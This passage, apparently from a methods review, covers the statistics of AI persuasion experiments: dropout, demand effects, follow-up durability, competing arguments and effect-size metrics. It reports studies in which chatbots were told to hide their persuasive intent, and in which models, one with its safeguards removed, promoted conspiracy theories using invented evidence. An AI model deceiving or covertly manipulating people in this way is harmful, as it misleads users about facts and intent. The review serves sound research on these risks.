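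*The AI's Poker Face* lost many more people. Of the 870 who passed the first attention check, 19.3% left before giving a final answer. The researchers attributed this mostly to technical difficulties and found no significant difference between the four conditions (p = 0.064). This is only weak evidence that dropout was similar across conditions, because with about 218 people in each, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two conditions only if it was at least about 11 percentage points. If the people who left would have scored 20 points lower than the rest, an 11-point difference in dropout would bias the comparison by 2.2 points.

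*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested warnings about persuasive AI and happened to get the same p-value for one of them. The researchers repeated the analysis without that warning, and the overall result barely changed.

Equal dropout rates can hide a difference in who left. About 10% of participants dropped out of the Canadian election experiment by Lin and colleagues, and 11% dropped out of the Polish one. Dropout didn't differ significantly between the bots supporting each candidate. But if people who opposed each bot's candidate had been more likely to quit, the rates could still be equal, and both bots would look more persuasive than they were. Researchers can check for this by comparing the starting characteristics of those who stayed in each group. In Poland, the two groups differed by no more than 0.06 standard deviations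 on any of 21 characteristics, including which candidate people had preferred, so this kind of selective dropout can't have been common.

### Keeping everyone in the analysis

Researchers can reduce missing answers by letting people end the chat early and continue the survey. Someone who stops after two messages can still answer the final questions, and researchers should include those answers in the analysis.

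Researchers have to make assumptions about people who leave altogether. In the *Levers* study, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after assignment, with some evidence that the rate differed by condition. Hackenburg and colleagues repeated their analyses with each missing answer replaced by the person's first rating, which assumes that no one who quit had changed their mind, and the main results stayed the same. At a dropout rate of 3.5%, this assumption would lower an effect of 9.4 points to about 9.1. It would overstate the AI's effect if people had quit because the conversation was turning them against the policy.

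Bounds show how much missing answers could change the estimated effect. Suppose 950 of 1,000 people in the persuasive group and 980 of 1,000 in the neutral group give a final rating, with average ratings of 58 and 51. The Lee bounds method removes 30 people from the neutral group so that both groups have the same response rate. Removing the 30 highest ratings gives the largest possible effect, and removing the 30 lowest gives the smallest. If the 30 highest are all 100 and the 30 lowest are all 0, the effect is between 5.4 and 8.5 points.

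This range applies to people who would have finished the survey in either group. It assumes that the persuasive chat never kept anyone in the survey who would have quit during the neutral one. In two of the four expert-persuader experiments, a smaller share of participants dropped out with the AI than with human persuaders. The AI's advantage was still above zero at the lower bound.

If we assume nothing about the people who left, each missing rating could be anything from 0 to 100, and the effect in the example could be anywhere from 3.1 to 10.1 points. With 19.3% missing from each group, as in the voice experiment, the range would be nearly 39 points wide.

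## Whether participants answer to please the researcher

Someone who has just read nine minutes of arguments for a higher minimum wage may rate the policy more favorably because that seems to be the answer the researchers want. This would be a demand effect, a change in answers caused by participants' guesses about what the researcher wants. The psychologist Martin Orne raised the problem in 1962. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) summarizes his argument that participants try to be "good subjects" by looking for clues to the hypothesis in the recruitment notice, the researcher's behavior and the study materials, then acting in ways that confirm it.

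AI persuasion experiments seem especially vulnerable to participants answering to please the researcher. In the *Levers* study, participants answered the same three questions before and immediately after the conversation. A chatbot that argues for one side throughout makes it fairly obvious which answer the researchers want, and asking the questions beforehand gives participants another hint about the study's purpose.

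### Why a neutral chat doesn't remove the problem

A control group removes a demand effect only if both groups feel it equally:

Measured effect = true effect + demand effect in the treatment group − demand effect in the control group

If a hint from the pretest shifts both groups' ratings equally, the shift cancels out when the groups are compared. But if the chatbot's one-sided arguments raise the treatment group's ratings by 3 points because people want to help the researchers, a true effect of 4 points will look like 7. The control group, who chatted about dogs, learned nothing about which answer the researchers wanted, so their ratings can't correct for this. Random assignment doesn't help either, because the treatment itself creates this difference between the groups.

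Comparisons between two persuasive chatbots are less vulnerable to demand effects, in which participants give the answer they think the researcher wants. Both chatbots make that answer clear, so most of the effect should cancel out unless one is much pushier than the other.

### Telling participants the hypothesis

If participants want to please researchers, telling them the hypothesis should make the measured effects larger. Mummolo and Peterson tested this by repeating five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people from MTurk and the survey company Qualtrics. In one, people read about a white supremacist group's planned rally, and the treatment group's version emphasized free speech. In another, people chose between news stories from different outlets.

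The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about the study's purpose. Some got no information, some got a hint and others read the hypothesis. In one survey, different groups read opposite hypotheses. In three surveys, some participants could also earn a $0.25 bonus if their answers supported the hypothesis.

Without a bonus, the information didn't make the effects detectably larger in any of the experiments. With a bonus, the effect grew by 14 percentage points in an MTurk experiment about military force and by about 5 in another about welfare, but it didn't grow among the Qualtrics participants. Some people can evidently adjust their answers to fit a hypothesis, but they seem to do so only when paid.

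Later work mostly agrees. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports tests with 2,254 people. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that demand effects have limited potential impact and that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

This evidence is less reassuring for experiments that use a ten-minute conversation, because many of Mummolo and Peterson's participants never took in the hypothesis. Among participants told nothing about it, 33% picked the correct hypothesis from a list. Stating it raised that share by 14 percentage points in the rally experiment and 19 in the news experiment. If knowing the hypothesis moved a person's answer by 5 points, the average would move by only about 1 point if another 19% of participants knew it, and a change that small is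 hard to detect.

Almost everyone who finishes a persuasive chat knows which side the chatbot took. To please the researcher, they only have to agree with the chatbot, without working out how their answers will compare with those of a group they can't see. A friendly chatbot may also bring back some of the social pressure that an ordinary online survey avoids. Survey participants' indifference to what the researchers hope to find should carry over better to chats, because the participants are still strangers doing a paid task.

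Mummolo and Peterson also looked at people who had correctly guessed the purpose of an earlier experiment in the same survey. The next experiment's effect was 6 percentage points larger among them than among other participants, with a standard error of 4. They calculate that even if this difference were real and entirely due to people answering to please the researcher, it would have raised the average effect only from about 18 points to 21, because only 38% had guessed correctly. Under the same assumptions, the effect would be inflated by the full 6 points in a study where everyone knows the purpose.

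### Putting bounds on the demand effect

de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, propose creating demand on purpose to see how far it moves people. Researchers tell a random half of each group that they expect higher answers than normal, and tell the other half that they expect lower ones. These are invented average ratings after the conversation.

| What the researchers say they expect | Persuasive chatbot | Neutral chat |
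|---|---|---|
| Higher ratings than normal | 59 | 53 |
| Lower ratings than normal | 55 | 49 |

The smallest plausible effect compares the treatment group's low answer with the control group's high one, and the largest does the reverse:

- Lower bound: 55 − 53 = 2 points
- Upper bound: 59 − 49 = 10 points

Chance adds further uncertainty. With a pretest and 500 people in each of the four groups, each bound has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the lower bound is less than two standard errors from zero.

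The 4-point gaps in the table are realistic. de Quidt and colleagues tried the method on 11 tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, in experiments with about 19,000 people. Statements like those in the table produced an average gap of 0.13 SDs between the high and low answers, or 3.9 points if the SD is 30. In a stronger version, they told people they would be doing the researchers a favor if they gave more, or less, than normal. The average gap was then 0.6 SDs, or 18 points. If both groups had gaps that large, the range for the chatbot's effect would be 36 points wide.

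The method works only if the researchers' statement is a stronger cue than anything participants had already guessed. That is plausible for a money-sharing game but doubtful after ten minutes of one-sided argument. If people still thought the researchers wanted agreement, the 55 in the table and the lower bound would both be too high. The stronger request is less prone to this problem, but its bounds may be too wide to be useful. Telling people that lower ratings are expected could also make them examine the chatbot's arguments more critically, which would change their real opinions as well as their answers.

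### What happens when people know the chatbot's goal

No AI persuasion study appears to have used either method in full. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) comes closest. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each talked with a chatbot about one of 60 policies on which the *Levers* study had found relatively large effects. Ratings moved toward the chatbot's side by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale when people saw no disclosure, and by 13.1 when they saw a label identifying it as AI. They moved by only 6.3 points among people who also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue and the order to hide its goal.

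*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* found a similar reduction in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. People who first read a warning about persuasive AI shifted 48% less than people who saw no warning. A version of the warning that also told people which side the AI would argue reduced the shift by 3.5 points, about the same as the 3.2 points for the general warning.

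If people had been agreeing mainly to please, telling them the wanted answer should not have halved the shift. This is good evidence that participants weren't simply eager to agree, but we can't tell from it how much of the original 12.6 points was a demand effect. The disclosure described what a campaign wanted, which may not be what participants thought the researchers wanted. A warning about manipulation could even have led participants to think the researchers hoped for resistance, in which case part of the reduction would itself be a demand effect. However, the people who saw the instructions also reported arguing back more, which fits real resistance.

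### Later surveys and costly actions

If a survey weeks later seems to come from a different organization, people have little reason to repeat an answer they gave to please the original researchers. An effect that is still there is therefore unlikely to be a demand effect. But if the effect has gone, researchers can't conclude that it was never real, because people also forget arguments that convinced them. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) tested conversations with a chatbot and found that most effects had weakened by the second survey, which could reflect either forgetting or a demand effect. A follow-up that people recognize as part of the same study is a weaker check, because they may remember which answer the researchers seemed to want.

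Signing a petition or donating money is a bigger sacrifice than giving a survey answer, but people will sacrifice something to please the researcher. In one task that paid people for effort, de Quidt and colleagues estimate that participants valued pleasing the researcher as much as a 20% increase in pay. A wish to please could therefore easily explain the extra 8 pence that people gave in the first petition experiment, but it is a less convincing explanation for signing a real petition by name.

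### Paying people for correct answers

Researchers can also pay participants to get the answer right, so that following bad advice costs them money. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, recruited 1,242 Americans for an experiment with a ten-question quiz. Some people took the quiz alone, while others chatted about each question with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader. The software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The most accurate quiz takers won £10, twice the basic fee, and the most successful human persuaders could win the same amount.

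In Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment, the AI got people to choose its assigned answer more often than the human persuaders did, whether that answer was right or wrong. When it argued for wrong answers, people's accuracy and earnings fell. The researchers had told participants that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful", so following it wasn't an obvious way to please anyone.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, used a choice between two index funds with different fees. In an invented example, one fund takes £1 from each payment and 10% of the final value, while the other takes £4 and 5%. If the index does not move, an investor who pays in £100 keeps 99 × 0.90 = £89.10 with the first fund and 96 × 0.95 = £91.20 with the second. Both funds follow the same index, so the second is better whatever the market does. For a payment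 of £40, the first would be better.

The software randomly chose which fund a chatbot running GPT-5 mini would promote. Compared with no advice, promoting the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by 23.6 percentage points, and promoting the worse fund lowered that share by 29.3 points. The effects were no smaller when the researchers presented the chatbot as belonging to a bank with a financial interest in the choice.

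Payment rules out one kind of demand effect, in which people know the right answer but give a different one to be agreeable. It is less effective against demand effects among people who don't know the answer. One of the quiz questions asked which civilization had no written language, the Incan or the "Shiamesh", which the researchers had invented. Someone with no idea seems to lose nothing by agreeing with the persuader, and neither does an investor who can't work out the fees. Researchers also can't use this method for most political opinions, because they can't pay people for holding the correct view on, for example, the minimum wage.

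### Hiding the persuasion

Participants who don't notice a persuasion attempt can't go along with it to please the researcher. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real catalog. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to promote.

| How people chose | Chose a promoted book |
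|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked promoted books higher | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade subtly and hide its intent | 40.7% |

Only 22.3% of the people who talked with the openly persuasive but unlabeled chatbot reported noticing any bias. If all of them chose a promoted book just to please the researchers, and would otherwise have chosen one at the neutral chatbot's rate of 26.8%, that would explain about 16 points of the 34-percentage-point gap between the two chatbots. Most people who followed the promotion must therefore have had another reason.

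Hiding the promotion doesn't remove every demand effect. People who thought the study was testing a shopping assistant might still have followed its recommendations to be cooperative. Salvi and colleagues checked whether people valued their choice by offering them $1 instead of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the conditions, so persuaded people didn't give up their books more readily than others. But most people took the dollar, so the choice of book mattered little to them. They would probably be harder to steer on a political issue they cared about. An eight-week experiment on stealth persuasion, covered in a later section, also relies on people not noticing the attempt.

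### Participants who answer against the chatbot

Some participants, whom psychologists call "negativistic subjects", dislike being lectured and may lower their ratings out of annoyance, even if they found the arguments convincing. In Mummolo and Peterson's first news experiment, but not their second, telling people the hypothesis made them slightly less likely to confirm it. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), a small exploratory experiment on defense spending, found that opinions moved away from the chatbot's position when its arguments clashed with people's values. Those people may have become more opposed, or they may only have been expressing irritation.

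The two kinds of demand effect can partly cancel out. If 20% of participants add 10 points to please the researcher and 10% subtract 10 points out of annoyance, the average rises by only 1 point, even though 30% of the ratings are wrong by 10 points. The bounding method still works if a few participants respond out of annoyance, but if many do, asking for higher ratings could produce lower ones, and the bounds would no longer contain the true effect.

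If annoyed participants hid their agreement from the researcher, a chatbot would look less persuasive than it is, especially a pushy one. A later survey that seems unrelated can help here too, because those participants would have less reason to keep hiding their agreement. The measured effect could then grow even as they forgot some of the arguments.

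## Testing whether an effect lasts and survives opposing arguments

Researchers measured most of the effects described so far within minutes of a conversation in which participants heard only one side. A political campaign lasts for weeks, so people have time to forget an argument and many chances to hear the reply. To measure how much of an effect remains under those conditions, researchers need to survey participants again later and have them hear opposing arguments too.

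### Asking again a month later

In a follow-up, researchers invite everyone back after a fixed delay and ask the same questions again, without repeating the conversation. Each round of questions is called a wave. Panels such as Prolific give every participant an ID, which lets researchers match a person's answers across waves. The usual summary is

Share retained = effect at follow-up / immediate effect

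In the invented example, the chatbot's immediate effect was 7 points. If the treatment group averages 53.8 a month later and the control group averages 51, the effect is then 2.8 points, or 40% of the immediate effect.

This share is much less certain than either effect looks. If 1,300 of the 2,000 participants return, and the correlation with their first answers has fallen from 0.8 to 0.7, the later effect has a standard error of about 1.19 points, compared with 0.80 for the immediate one. For a ratio, the relative errors combine:

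SE of the share / share ≈ √((0.80/7)² + (1.19/2.8)²) ≈ 0.44

The standard error of the 40% is therefore about 18 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5% to 75%. The formula treats the two errors as unrelated, but the same people answer both times, so the errors usually go in the same direction and the correct interval is somewhat narrower.

### What follow-ups have found

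| Study and treatment | Delay | Share retained | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (*Levers*), first set of GPT-4o conversations | 1 month | 36% | 15–57% at most |
| The same, second set | 1 month | 42% | 17–67% at most |
| Chen and colleagues (2025), chatbot | 5 weeks | 57% | 38–76% |
| The same, three-minute video | 5 weeks | 56% | 33–80% |

The *Levers* intervals are the widest that fit the reported p-values (below 0.001). The other two are calculated from the published standard errors, assuming the estimates are independent.

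Chen and colleagues' chatbot raised support for immigrants' access to benefits by 0.363 scale points at first (SE 0.027) and 0.206 five weeks later (SE 0.032), so about 57% of the effect remained. This is more than the 36% to 42% in *Levers*, but the interval around the 57% estimate includes 42% and comes close to 36%, so the two results may be consistent. The video's effect fell at almost the same rate, from 0.349 to 0.196 points. At least on this issue, there is no sign that the effect of a conversation lasts longer than that of a video.

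In an earlier study, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had believers in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, while a control group chatted about something unrelated. Their paper, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, reported that the conversation reduced belief by about 20% and that the effect remained two months later.

*Science*, which published the paper, later issued an *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, in which Phelan wrote that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added faulty rows to the public data. The researchers told the journal that their corrected results matched the original ones in direction, statistical significance and approximate size. The corrected data they released in September 2026 cover 748 people in the first experiment, the only one with follow-ups,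 and 1,346 in the second. The summary published with the data still gives a reduction of about 20% that remained after two months.

Beliefs about whether something happened may be easier to change permanently than attitudes to a policy, which also depend on a person's values. The evidence that debunking one conspiracy theory also reduces belief in later ones is weaker. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports on conversations with language models in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. One to two months later, participants' belief in other conspiracy theories was lower in some analyses but not in others.

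An effect that "persisted" may only have been still detectable, so readers need to know what share of it remained. For example, *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) found that a chatbot reduced polarization by 20 percentage points, "with effects persisting for one month". That wording could describe an effect of either 20 points or 5 points after a month.

A single follow-up also can't show whether an effect will keep shrinking. If 40% of an effect remains after one month and it keeps shrinking at the same rate, 16% will remain after two months and 6% after three. But the effect might have dropped to 40% within days and then stayed there. To tell these cases apart, researchers need at least two follow-ups, such as the ones Costello, Pennycook and Rand ran after 10 days and two months. Researchers can also randomly assign different people to different delays,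 so that each person answers the same questions fewer times.

### The "one third" in the election study

Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned voters to talk with a bot supporting Kamala Harris or one supporting Donald Trump. Their widely quoted result, that about a third of the effect lasted more than a month, doesn't come from comparing these two groups at follow-up. It comes from a regression on each person's change:

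Follow-up answer − first answer = a + b × (second answer − first answer) + c × first answer

Lin and colleagues interpret b as the share of the immediate change that remained. For candidate preference, b was 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.44). About 16% of participants didn't return. If all of them had gone back to their first answers, b would be 0.25.

The researchers chose this method because it detects lasting effects more often. In their simulations, it gave a significant result 85% of the time, while a comparison of the randomized groups at follow-up did so only 41% of the time. But the simulations assumed that the conversation was the only thing that changed people's answers between the first and second rating. Real answers also contain random errors, and these produce a positive b even without any persuasion. A careless first answer is likely to be corrected in the second,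 and the follow-up answer will then tend to agree with the correction. If any two of a person's three answers have a correlation of 0.8 and the chatbot has no effect at all, b will be

0.8 / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.44

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is correlational, but argue that little else could have changed people's opinions during an eight-minute conversation. This rules out most outside events but not random errors. Measuring b in a group that had a neutral chat would show how large it is without persuasion.

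Comparing the randomized groups avoids the problem. On candidate preference, the difference between the groups at follow-up was 26% of the original effect and was not statistically significant. The results for people's stated vote, given as differences between the two groups in percentage points, show how much the two methods can differ.

| Stated vote | Immediate effect | Effect at follow-up | Share from the randomized groups | Share from the regression |
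|---|---|---|---|---|
| For Harris | 3.06 | 2.97 | 97% | 50% |
| For Trump | 2.22 | 0.04 | 2% | 63% |

It is unlikely that the bots' influence on votes for Harris lasted almost fully while their influence on votes for Trump vanished. The estimated share of the effect that lasted was 97% for Harris and 2% for Trump, but the immediate effects were small and the follow-up estimates imprecise, so the confidence intervals run from about 5% to 190% for Harris and from about −115% to 119% for Trump.

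*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, cites the one-third figure as evidence against the criticism that the initial shifts were volatile and didn't matter. The randomized comparison is too imprecise to show whether the shifts lasted, since it is consistent with about a quarter of the initial effect remaining and also with none remaining.

The immediate effects on stated votes were larger in the study's other two elections. In Canada, the bot supporting Mark Carney raised Carney's share by 8.4 percentage points compared with the bot supporting Pierre Poilievre, and the Poilievre bot raised Poilievre's share by 9.8 points. In Poland, the equivalent effects were 9.5 points for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki. A follow-up of the same size there would have had a better chance of measuring how much of these effects lasted.

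### What can distort a follow-up

Of the 5,198 people in Chen and colleagues' first experiment, 3,412 (66%) answered again five weeks later. Such dropout can distort the estimated share of the effect that lasts, even if equal numbers leave the treatment and control groups. In this invented example, half the participants are interested in politics.

| | Immediate effect | Effect a month later | Share who return |
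|---|---|---|---|
| Interested in politics | 10 points | 5 points | 90% |
| Not interested | 4 points | 2 points | 40% |

Across everyone, the effect falls from 7 points to 3.5, so half of it lasts. But interested people make up 69% of those who return, and the effect among returners is 4.1 points. Dividing 4.1 by the original 7 therefore overstates the share of the effect that lasts, putting it at about 58%.

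A simple fix is to calculate both effects from only the people who returned, which gives 4.1/8.2 = 50%. That share is right because both kinds of people retain half of the effect, but 4.1 points is still too high for the full sample. Researchers can correct this by weighting each person who returned by 1 divided by their probability of returning, estimated from their first-wave answers. The weights here are 1.11 for interested people and 2.5 for the rest, which brings the later effect back to 3.5 points. Weighting fails if people stay away for a reason that the first survey didn't measure.

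Bounding the effect requires fewer assumptions, but the bounds are often too wide to be useful at a one-month follow-up. If 34% of the answers on a five-point scale are missing from each group and we assume nothing about the missing people, the range of possible effects is 2.75 scale points wide. That is 13 times the effect Chen and colleagues found at follow-up. Lee bounds are much narrower when the two groups return at similar rates.

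Taking the first survey can also change people's later answers, which survey researchers call panel conditioning. Someone who has answered questions about the minimum wage may start to notice news about it, but this cancels out if it happens equally in both groups. Memory is harder to deal with because the two groups remember different answers. A person who rated the policy 58 right after the persuasive chat may repeat that number a month later, after forgetting the arguments, while someone in the control group repeats a 51. The effect then seems to last because people are repeating their earlier answers.

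To test whether answering questions right after the conversation helps the effect last, researchers can randomly assign some people in each group to answer only at the end. If the effect after a month is 3 points among people who answered both times and 2 points among those who answered only at the end, the earlier questions probably helped it last. Like a test for pretest sensitization, this requires a very large sample because it measures a difference between two effects.

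The main reason to recontact the control group on the same schedule as the treatment group is that events between the waves can change opinions in both. If a popular documentary about low pay came out after the first wave, the treatment group's average might rise from 58 to 60 and the control group's from 51 to 56. The chatbot's effect, measured as the difference between the groups, would have fallen from 7 points to 4, but researchers who looked only at the treatment group would think it had grown. Recontacting the control group before the documentary and the treatment group after it would also lead them to overestimate the effect.

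In this example, the effect may have shrunk without anyone forgetting anything, because the control group heard similar arguments elsewhere. Either way, the campaign gained less from the conversation than it first appeared to. But a researcher studying memory shouldn't attribute the whole decline to forgetting.

### Why opposing effects may not cancel out

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman argued that one-sided experiments are a poor guide to politics, where people usually hear competing frames. A frame is a message that emphasizes one consideration, such as free speech or public safety in a dispute about an extremist group's rally. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), they found that the quality of a frame mattered more than how often people heard it, and that competition changed the influence of frames but didn't eliminate it.

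Researchers can study competing arguments by randomly assigning people to hear one side, the other, both or neither. These are invented average ratings of a policy.

| | No opposing chatbot | Opposing chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No supporting chatbot | 50 | 43 |
| Supporting chatbot | 57 | 54 |

People who hear both chatbots end at 54, not at the 50 we would expect if their separate 7-point effects cancelled out. The supporting chatbot raises ratings by 7 points when it is unopposed, but by 11, from 43 to 54, when people also hear the opposing chatbot. Its evidence may answer the opposing chatbot's best argument, which wouldn't matter much to people who never heard that argument. With different arguments, the opposing chatbot could have the larger effect, or both could lose most of their influence.

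The two one-sided groups can't show any of this, however large they are. With a pretest and 500 people in each of the four groups, the 4-point difference between the supporting chatbot's two effects has a standard error of about 1.6 points. This is twice the standard error of the simple 7-point effect in an experiment also with 2,000 people.

When people hear the two sides at different times, the order can decide the result. In a simple model, each chatbot moves people 7 points toward its side, the effects add up, and 40% of each effect remains after a month.

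| Schedule | Average rating right after the second conversation |
|---|---|
| Both on the same day, in either order | 50 |
| Supporting chatbot, then the opposing one a month later | 50 + 2.8 − 7 = 45.8 |
| Opposing chatbot, then the supporting one a month later | 50 − 2.8 + 7 = 54.2 |

Identical arguments produce a gap of 8.4 points because the effect of the first one has had time to fade. *Dynamic Public Opinion* (Chong and Druckman, 2010) found this advantage for the latest message, but people who had thought carefully about the first message held more stable opinions and gave more weight to what they had heard earlier. A long conversation with an AI might encourage that kind of thinking, so the side that speaks first would lose less than the model predicts. Researchers can test this by randomizing both the order and the delay.

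### A chatbot for conspiracy theories and one against them

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true. Only people with ratings between 25 and 75 took part, so beliefs could move in either direction. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. They let the model invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

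| Model | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The figures are changes in belief on a 0–100 scale from before to after the conversation. The researchers did not include a neutral control group because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change in people who chatted about something else. A fifth model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories even when told to promote them, and lowered belief by 14.0 points.

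The first two versions of GPT-4o had about the same average effect whether they argued for or against a theory. In the first experiment, however, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post and said how likely they were to share it. Arguing against the theories reduced the share of people willing to post in support of one by 23.9 percentage points. Claude and Grok each increased that share by less than 9 points when they argued for the theories, and neither increase was statistically significant.

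Costello and colleagues suggest that debunking may therefore have the advantage when bots argue for both sides. This is plausible, but it relies on the separate effects of hearing each side alone. As the 2×2 example shows, these may not predict what happens when people hear both.

The study does test a rebuttal to the chatbots that promoted conspiracies. Immediately after giving their second rating, people read that the AI might have used false information, then talked with a new copy of GPT-4o instructed to rebut each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment, to 5.8 points below its starting level, and by 15.4 points in the second, to 3.2 points below that level. People evidently still responded to counterevidence after hearing the AI's false claims.

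The correcting AI had several advantages over the promoter, though. It had the promoter's instructions and the full transcript of the first conversation, and it spoke last, with no reply from the promoter, to people who had just confirmed that they had probably seen false claims. People may also have lowered their ratings because it was now obvious which answer the researchers considered right. Everyone who had talked with a promoter received both the notice and the rebuttal at once, so the results don't show which of them mattered, or whether a correction would work as well a month later. Researchers could test the effect of delay by varying it randomly, but that would mean leaving people misled in the meantime.

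### Two ways to score a correction

Whether a correction works also depends on which group it is compared with. Suppose people who heard nothing rate their belief in a false claim at 50, people who heard misinformation rate it at 60, and people who heard misinformation and then a correction rate it at 53. The correction lowered belief by 7 points compared with misinformation alone, but 3 points of the misinformation's effect remained compared with hearing nothing.

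A recent dispute is about whether to average these two quantities together. Chan and Albarracín combined 245 results from 75 studies and concluded that attempts to debunk misinformation about science were, on average, unsuccessful, with a non-significant effect of 0.11 SDs. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this average mixed the two kinds of effect. *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) explains that the original analysis gave the surviving effects of misinformation a negative sign and combined them with the effects of corrections, because debunking should mean removing a misconception, not just weakening it.

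In the example, the combined score would be (7 − 3)/2 = 2 points. It would be zero if the correction had removed exactly half of the misinformation's effect. Because the average can be near zero even when corrections help a lot, it is safer to report separately how much the correction lowered belief and how much of the misinformation's effect survived. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points and none of the promoter's effect survived, if people's first ratings approximate what they would have believed otherwise.

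### Putting rival AIs in front of the same person

Many studies that sound like contests don't have opposing persuaders argue with the same person. Lin and colleagues used bots for both candidates, but each voter met only one, so the difference between the two groups adds the bots' effects together instead of setting one against the other. Hackenburg and colleagues had AI and expert humans argue for the same stances, so the AI's higher score doesn't show which would be more persuasive if they argued opposite sides to the same person, even though the paper introduces the comparison by describing rivals who compete for the same audience, such as charities seeking donations.

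A chatbot that presents both sides partly tests whether an effect survives opposing arguments. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people each discussed a topic with a chatbot that was balanced, always disagreed with them or always agreed. The researchers judged from the conversation logs that 31% of people changed their opinion with the balanced chatbot, 59% with the opposing one and 33% with the agreeing one. This suggests that hearing both sides leads fewer people to change their minds than hearing only the other side. However, each group had fewer than 30 people, and the 28-point gap between the balanced and opposing chatbots has a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 53 points. A balanced chatbot also may not argue either case as strongly as it could.

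Experiments in which two AIs compete to persuade the same person about politics still seem to be rare. Researchers could run them in a shared chat where both AIs see every message and can rebut each other. They would need to randomize which AI speaks first and give both the same word limit and response delay, since a debater's speed and length seem to matter so much. They would also have to let participants ignore one of the AIs. A participant who replies only to the AI they already agree with is in effect having a one-sided conversation, but dropping such people from the analysis could bias the results, because the treatment itself can affect whom they answer.

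## Expressing the size of an effect and comparing studies

Researchers could report the result of the invented experiment as any of these five numbers.

| Metric | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average ratings | 58 − 51 | 7 points |
| The same, in SDs of opinions | 7/30 | 0.23 SDs |
| The same, in SDs of changes in opinion | 7/19 | 0.37 SDs |
| Difference in the share of supporters | 56% − 48% | 8 percentage points |
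| Persuasion rate | 8/52 | 15% |

A headline writer could give a sixth figure, 17% more supporters, because 56 is 17% more than 48. All six are correct, but someone who compares 0.37 SDs from one study with 0.23 SDs from another could conclude that the first chatbot was much more persuasive, even if both moved people by 7 points.

### Effects in standard deviations

Studies use different scales, so researchers often divide the effect by the SD of people's answers. The result is called Cohen's d:

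d = (treatment average − control average) / SD

Hedges' g is d corrected for small samples, in which d comes out slightly too large. The correction multiplies d by about 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the number of participants. It lowers d by 4% with 20 participants and by almost nothing with 2,000.

The choice of SD matters much more, because changes in opinion vary less than opinions do. If the correlation between first and second answers is 0.8, the SD of the changes is 30 × √(2 × 0.2) ≈ 19 points. If the correlation is 0.9, the SD is about 13 points, and the same 7-point effect becomes 0.52 SDs.

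It isn't always clear which SD a study used. In the first experiment of *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, the information instruction raised support for the petition by 0.20, in units that the researchers call "standardized pre–post change". If these are SDs of the change in opinion, and the correlation between opinions before and after was 0.8, the effect was about 0.13 SDs of opinion.

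The sample and the questions also affect d. In each row of this table, the chatbot is exactly as persuasive as before.

| Design | SD | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 30 points | 0.23 SDs |
| Only people with moderate views take part | 15 points | 0.47 SDs |
| Ratings are the average of three questions | 26.5 points | 0.26 SDs |
| People can only answer yes or no | 50 percentage points | 0.16 SDs |

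If a more uniform sample has half the standard deviation, the same 7-point effect becomes twice as large when standardized. Readers can adjust for most of these differences if a study reports the raw effect, the length of the scale and the standard deviation.

### Supporters and the persuasion rate

The difference in the share of supporters depends on how high a rating must be for researchers to count someone as a supporter. If ratings followed a bell curve with an SD of 30, raising the average from 51 to 58 would increase the share of people above 50 by 9.2 percentage points, but the share above 80 by only 6.5 points.

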